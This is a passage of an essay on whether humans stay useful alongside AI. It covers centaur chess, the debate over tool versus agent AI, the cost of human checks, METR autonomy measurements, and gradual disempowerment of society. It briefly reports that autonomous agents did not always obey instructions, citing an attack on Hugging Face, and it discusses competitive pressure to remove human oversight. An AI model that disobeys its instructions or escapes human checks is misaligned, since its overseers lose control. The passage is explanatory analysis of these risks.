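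People still helped by preparing openings, comparing programs that disagreed and exploiting an opponent's known weaknesses. But they also took longer, misread the analysis and made operating mistakes. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen dates the turning point to around 2007, when games increasingly depended on human errors as trivial as a misplaced click. Nickel's results suggest this date is several years too early. But in 2017 a program won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third.

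Human help remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. The Washington Times (2016) reports that the 28th world champion won four games and drew twelve in a final where 87 per cent of games were draws. He said he won because he had the patience to feed his computer better ideas than his opponents did.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two wins, one of them thanks to a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a prepared move that both people and programs had overlooked. He thinks newer neural-network programs have almost ended such opportunities, and he reports strong tournaments without a single win.

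A centaur who always played the program's move would do as well as the program, apart from operating mistakes and lost time. To do better, she has to overrule it at the right moments. Suppose they disagree 100 times and the program is right in 97 of those cases. If she correctly overrules it in two of the three exceptions but wrongly overrules it three other times, she does worse than the program. When the program is this accurate, the earlier condition for synergy becomes almost impossible to meet.

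Software can also take over the human's old job in centaur chess, which was choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution cites a system that combines up to ten differently trained versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and plays better than AlphaZero alone. Nobody compared the system with a person choosing among the same versions.

### How other work differs from chess

A chess program can practise against itself millions of times because it can see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. An insurance claims handler, by contrast, may have to phone a plumber to find out what happened, and the policyholder and the insurer may disagree about what a good decision is.

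Results in chess also have an upper limit. Very good play by both sides nearly always leads to a draw, so once programs play that well, a person can add little. Medical research and school teaching have no comparable limit.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes Branwen's claim that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. A commenter replied that one cannot easily generalise from games with full information and limited options to everything people do. Branwen answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made exactly that generalisation when centaurs were winning. Both have a point. The history of chess cannot establish how long other partnerships will last, but it is no longer evidence that they will last.

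More capable AI may also learn to handle missing information and unclear results. It seems less likely to remove the need for somebody to decide whose interests a claims office or a school should serve. But a few directors could make that decision for a whole company, so it would not keep forty claims handlers employed.

### Tools that become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool so that people stay in charge. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

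Karnofsky distinguished AI tools from AI agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but a tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He expected that very advanced AI could be built as a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer in that form. Shneiderman's later preference for "supertools" over intelligent agents is similar.

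Branwen replies that people will choose agents because they want results. A driver, for example, wants a good route only as a means of arriving. An agent can also do everything a tool can, since it can always just give advice.

He adds that acting makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, or spend longer on a difficult question. Suppose a program writes code for a clinic's appointment system. If the program can only give advice, the developer has to run the code and report any errors, whereas a program that can run the code itself may find and correct ten errors before she has finished reading the first draft.

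A tool's advice may also lead its user to start using it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks for the best plan with the resources available, those resources include the AI system itself. A clinic that asks its software how to reduce missed appointments may learn that the cheapest solution is to let the software contact patients.

Branwen's comparison is weaker than it seems. An agent that could limit itself to advice may not do so reliably, and a hospital might pay more for software that cannot send a prescription. His argument about thinking was also only partly right, since language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text. But developers then trained them to use tools and carry out long tasks, and companies now sell coding agents that work from a single instruction. So far, events have followed Branwen's forecast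 more closely than Karnofsky's.

Tools do not guarantee human control either. A summary can leave out the main drawback of a plan, and a driver who has followed directions for years may no longer notice a bad route. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful for individual actions. For example, a developer can let an agent edit files by itself but allow it only to propose changes to patient records.

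### A six-minute bottleneck

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes and a person must supply 6 of them, for example to check the result. If AI makes the other 54 minutes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 60 ÷ (6 + 54/*s*)

A rival who lets AI do the whole task has no such limit.

| AI's speed compared with a person's | Speed-up with the person's 6 minutes | Speed-up without them |
|---|---|---|
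| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

If a company keeps a person for a step that makes up a tenth of the work, it cannot speed the work up more than tenfold, however fast the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When the AI works at twice a person's speed, giving it the human step as well makes little difference, but at a hundred times a person's speed, doing so makes the work almost eleven times faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the same reasoning to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, a firm that keeps the overseer can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

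In most work, the wages for a six-minute check matter more than the delay. At $50 an hour, the check costs $5. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of tasks and the person catches half of them. Checking 100 tasks then costs $500 and prevents one mistake, so it is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $500. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.02 per cent, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $50,000. Better AI would therefore confine human checks to work where mistakes are extremely expensive.

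The company could instead have her check one task in ten. Her average contribution would fall to 0.6 minutes per task, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold. But nine results in ten would reach customers without anyone checking them.

People can become more valuable for a time when their work is the bottleneck, as programmers do when they review AI-written code. But the bottleneck is also the step that would be most profitable for AI developers to automate next. Where speed decides who wins, as in trading or defending a network against attack, competition will probably lead organisations to remove a human step even if that step improves the average decision.

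### Autonomy in late 2026

METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

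*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, task length would reach a working month by the middle of 2027 if it doubled every four months, or by spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. Either trend could change before then.

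A system that fails half the time is also too unreliable to work unsupervised. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which METR's data fit a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If that held for a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time, it would complete tasks of about five hours 80 per cent of the time, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR also tests mainly software and research engineering, so its results are little guide to how AI would perform in nursing or teaching.

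AI companies are also automating their own research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

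OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the company's research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

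Both companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly, so independent tests are valuable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that agents could carry out research and could not yet judge its quality.

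Margondai and colleagues list other areas where people still lead, including reliability over long periods, knowing when one is wrong, and physical work. They cite a finding that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. They also list unfamiliar puzzles, but people's lead there has been shrinking fast. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of such puzzles, all of which people can solve, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it had risen to 62.7 per cent by September under the standard test conditions. A company that plans jobs around what AI cannot yet do may have to change its plans within a year.

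The first step in the objection had therefore not come true by October 2026, even in software. Agents working autonomously also did not always obey instructions, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown in July. An employer may have good reason to keep people involved long after an agent can do most of the work.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and others, extends the objection from jobs to whole societies. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can demand it, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no system disobeys its owner or seizes power.

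Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on work. If half the workforce went on strike, the government would soon lose 30 per cent of its income, so it would have to listen to the strikers. If taxes on work later supply only 4 per cent, with most of the rest coming from a few companies that run AI systems, the same strike would cost the government 2 per cent. Those companies would then have far more influence over the next law than the strikers.

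Losses of influence can also reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends less on citizens may weaken the rules that protect them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this scenario from wide use of AI, through the loss of viable jobs, to people being unable to afford basic needs. According to the paper, many systems and organisations contribute to this outcome, so better training of individual models would not be enough, and much of the remedy is likely to lie in how society adopts AI and supports people.

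A serious problem for human-centred design is that fewer offices might need staff each year, even if every office has a tool that its staff can understand and stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for their omissions and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Companies and governments can interrupt that progress, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but cancelling one product is a small interruption, and competitors had little reason to follow.

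Another reason for doubt is that pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. Economic usefulness is therefore not the only source of power. But pensioners live under governments whose officials, police and soldiers are people, many with elderly parents, who could refuse an order to ignore an election. A state that had automated those jobs too would be harder to restrain. The scenario remains mostly theoretical, because no society has yet tried to run without needing most of its people.

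### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that greater capability will not quickly give AI control of the economy. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes inventing a method from developing it into products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products well.

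Electric motors brought factories limited gains while owners simply substituted them for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI systems, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. This control would include specifying tasks, limiting what systems can access, monitoring them and auditing the results, as well as approving outputs.

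Demirer and colleagues' software data fit this view well, since AI increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software released. Anthropic's figures fit it less well, at least for companies that already employ many AI specialists. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took six months.

Slow adoption gives people time to retrain and governments time to act, but it does not refute the objection. Factories took decades to adopt electricity properly, but they eventually replaced their steam engines. The prediction about control also faces Bainbridge's problem that a person cannot reliably check a machine that makes better decisions than she does. Audits by other means and limits on access would help, but one person might be able to set them for a thousand agents.

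### Comparative advantage and its limits

Economists often answer fears of complete replacement with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in the nineteenth century. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it cannot do everything at once while computing power is scarce.

Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 60 pages of legal analysis or translate 20 pages, while a person can write 2 pages of analysis or translate 4. If she spends the hour translating, she gives up 2 pages of analysis but frees 12 minutes of the system's time, in which it can write 12 pages. Together they produce 10 more pages of analysis than if she had written and the system had translated those 4 pages, so there is still useful work for her.

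The principle does not guarantee that this work will pay her enough to live on. An hour of her translation saves 12 minutes of computing time. If the system costs $100 an hour to run, no employer would pay her more than $20 for that hour, and if the cost falls to $10, the most she could earn falls to $2.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Energy, science and food production might be bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality might be supplementary.

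Restrepo shows that comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck work for people. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply would stay limited while AI expanded everything else, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. Eventually it would be worth using AI to produce energy too. Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise, so a very large partner can produce everything.

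In the long run, pay for a given skill can be no higher than the cost of the computing power needed to replace it:

highest possible wage = price of a unit of computing power × units needed to reproduce the work

This limit also applies to supplementary work that nobody automates, since an employer would automate it if wages rose above the limit. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has another valuable use. But they no longer grow with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

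The world's computing capacity could take a long time to match that of all human brains. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Computing capacity would therefore have to grow by a factor of between 8,000 and 8 million to equal the combined capacity of eight billion brains. The comparison is very rough, because software may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

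In his model, total wages also never fall below their level before such AI existed, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. They would move there if they could earn more than outside. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, workers in the zone would have to pay those prices too.

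The result applies to workers as a group, so a translator's wage could collapse while others rose. Restrepo expects that if computing power limits automation, AI will take over tasks gradually and workers can move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly make a skill much less valuable. He suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

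Fortune (2026) reported him as concluding that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough. In the paper, he claims only that much of today's work may never be automated. Even then, he concludes, the economy would be barely affected if half of us stopped working. Wages could still be good, but *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people would lose influence under these conditions.

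### Work that people keep by choice or by law

People can keep some jobs because customers prefer a human to a machine. A phone can run a chess program that would beat any grandmaster, yet people still play chess and watch the world championship. They are interested in what a person can do, so a stronger machine is no substitute. Restrepo thinks live performance and hospitality may survive as human work for similar reasons.

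He is less sure about care. An AI therapist might be as capable as the best human therapists and available at any hour. Few parents would refuse better medical treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Some patients will still value being understood by another person, but if the AI were much cheaper, only richer patients might be able to afford a human therapist.

Law can protect a human role from competition, because every company has to follow the same rule. Suppose a country requires a person to make the decision whenever an insurer wants to refuse a claim. If insurers refuse one claim in ten, and each decision takes 20 minutes at $30 an hour, the rule adds $1 to the average cost of a claim. No insurer in that country can gain an advantage by leaving the person out. The person's decision matters, though, only if they have the time and authority to disagree. A similar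 rule would be much harder to keep in trading or war, where a rival abroad can ignore it and win by being faster.

Tournament chess works because its rules ban help from computers and so protect the contest between two people, which is what players and spectators value. A society could make similar rules for juries, classrooms or elections if enough people valued human participation for its own sake. They would then have to accept that AI might sometimes have done better.
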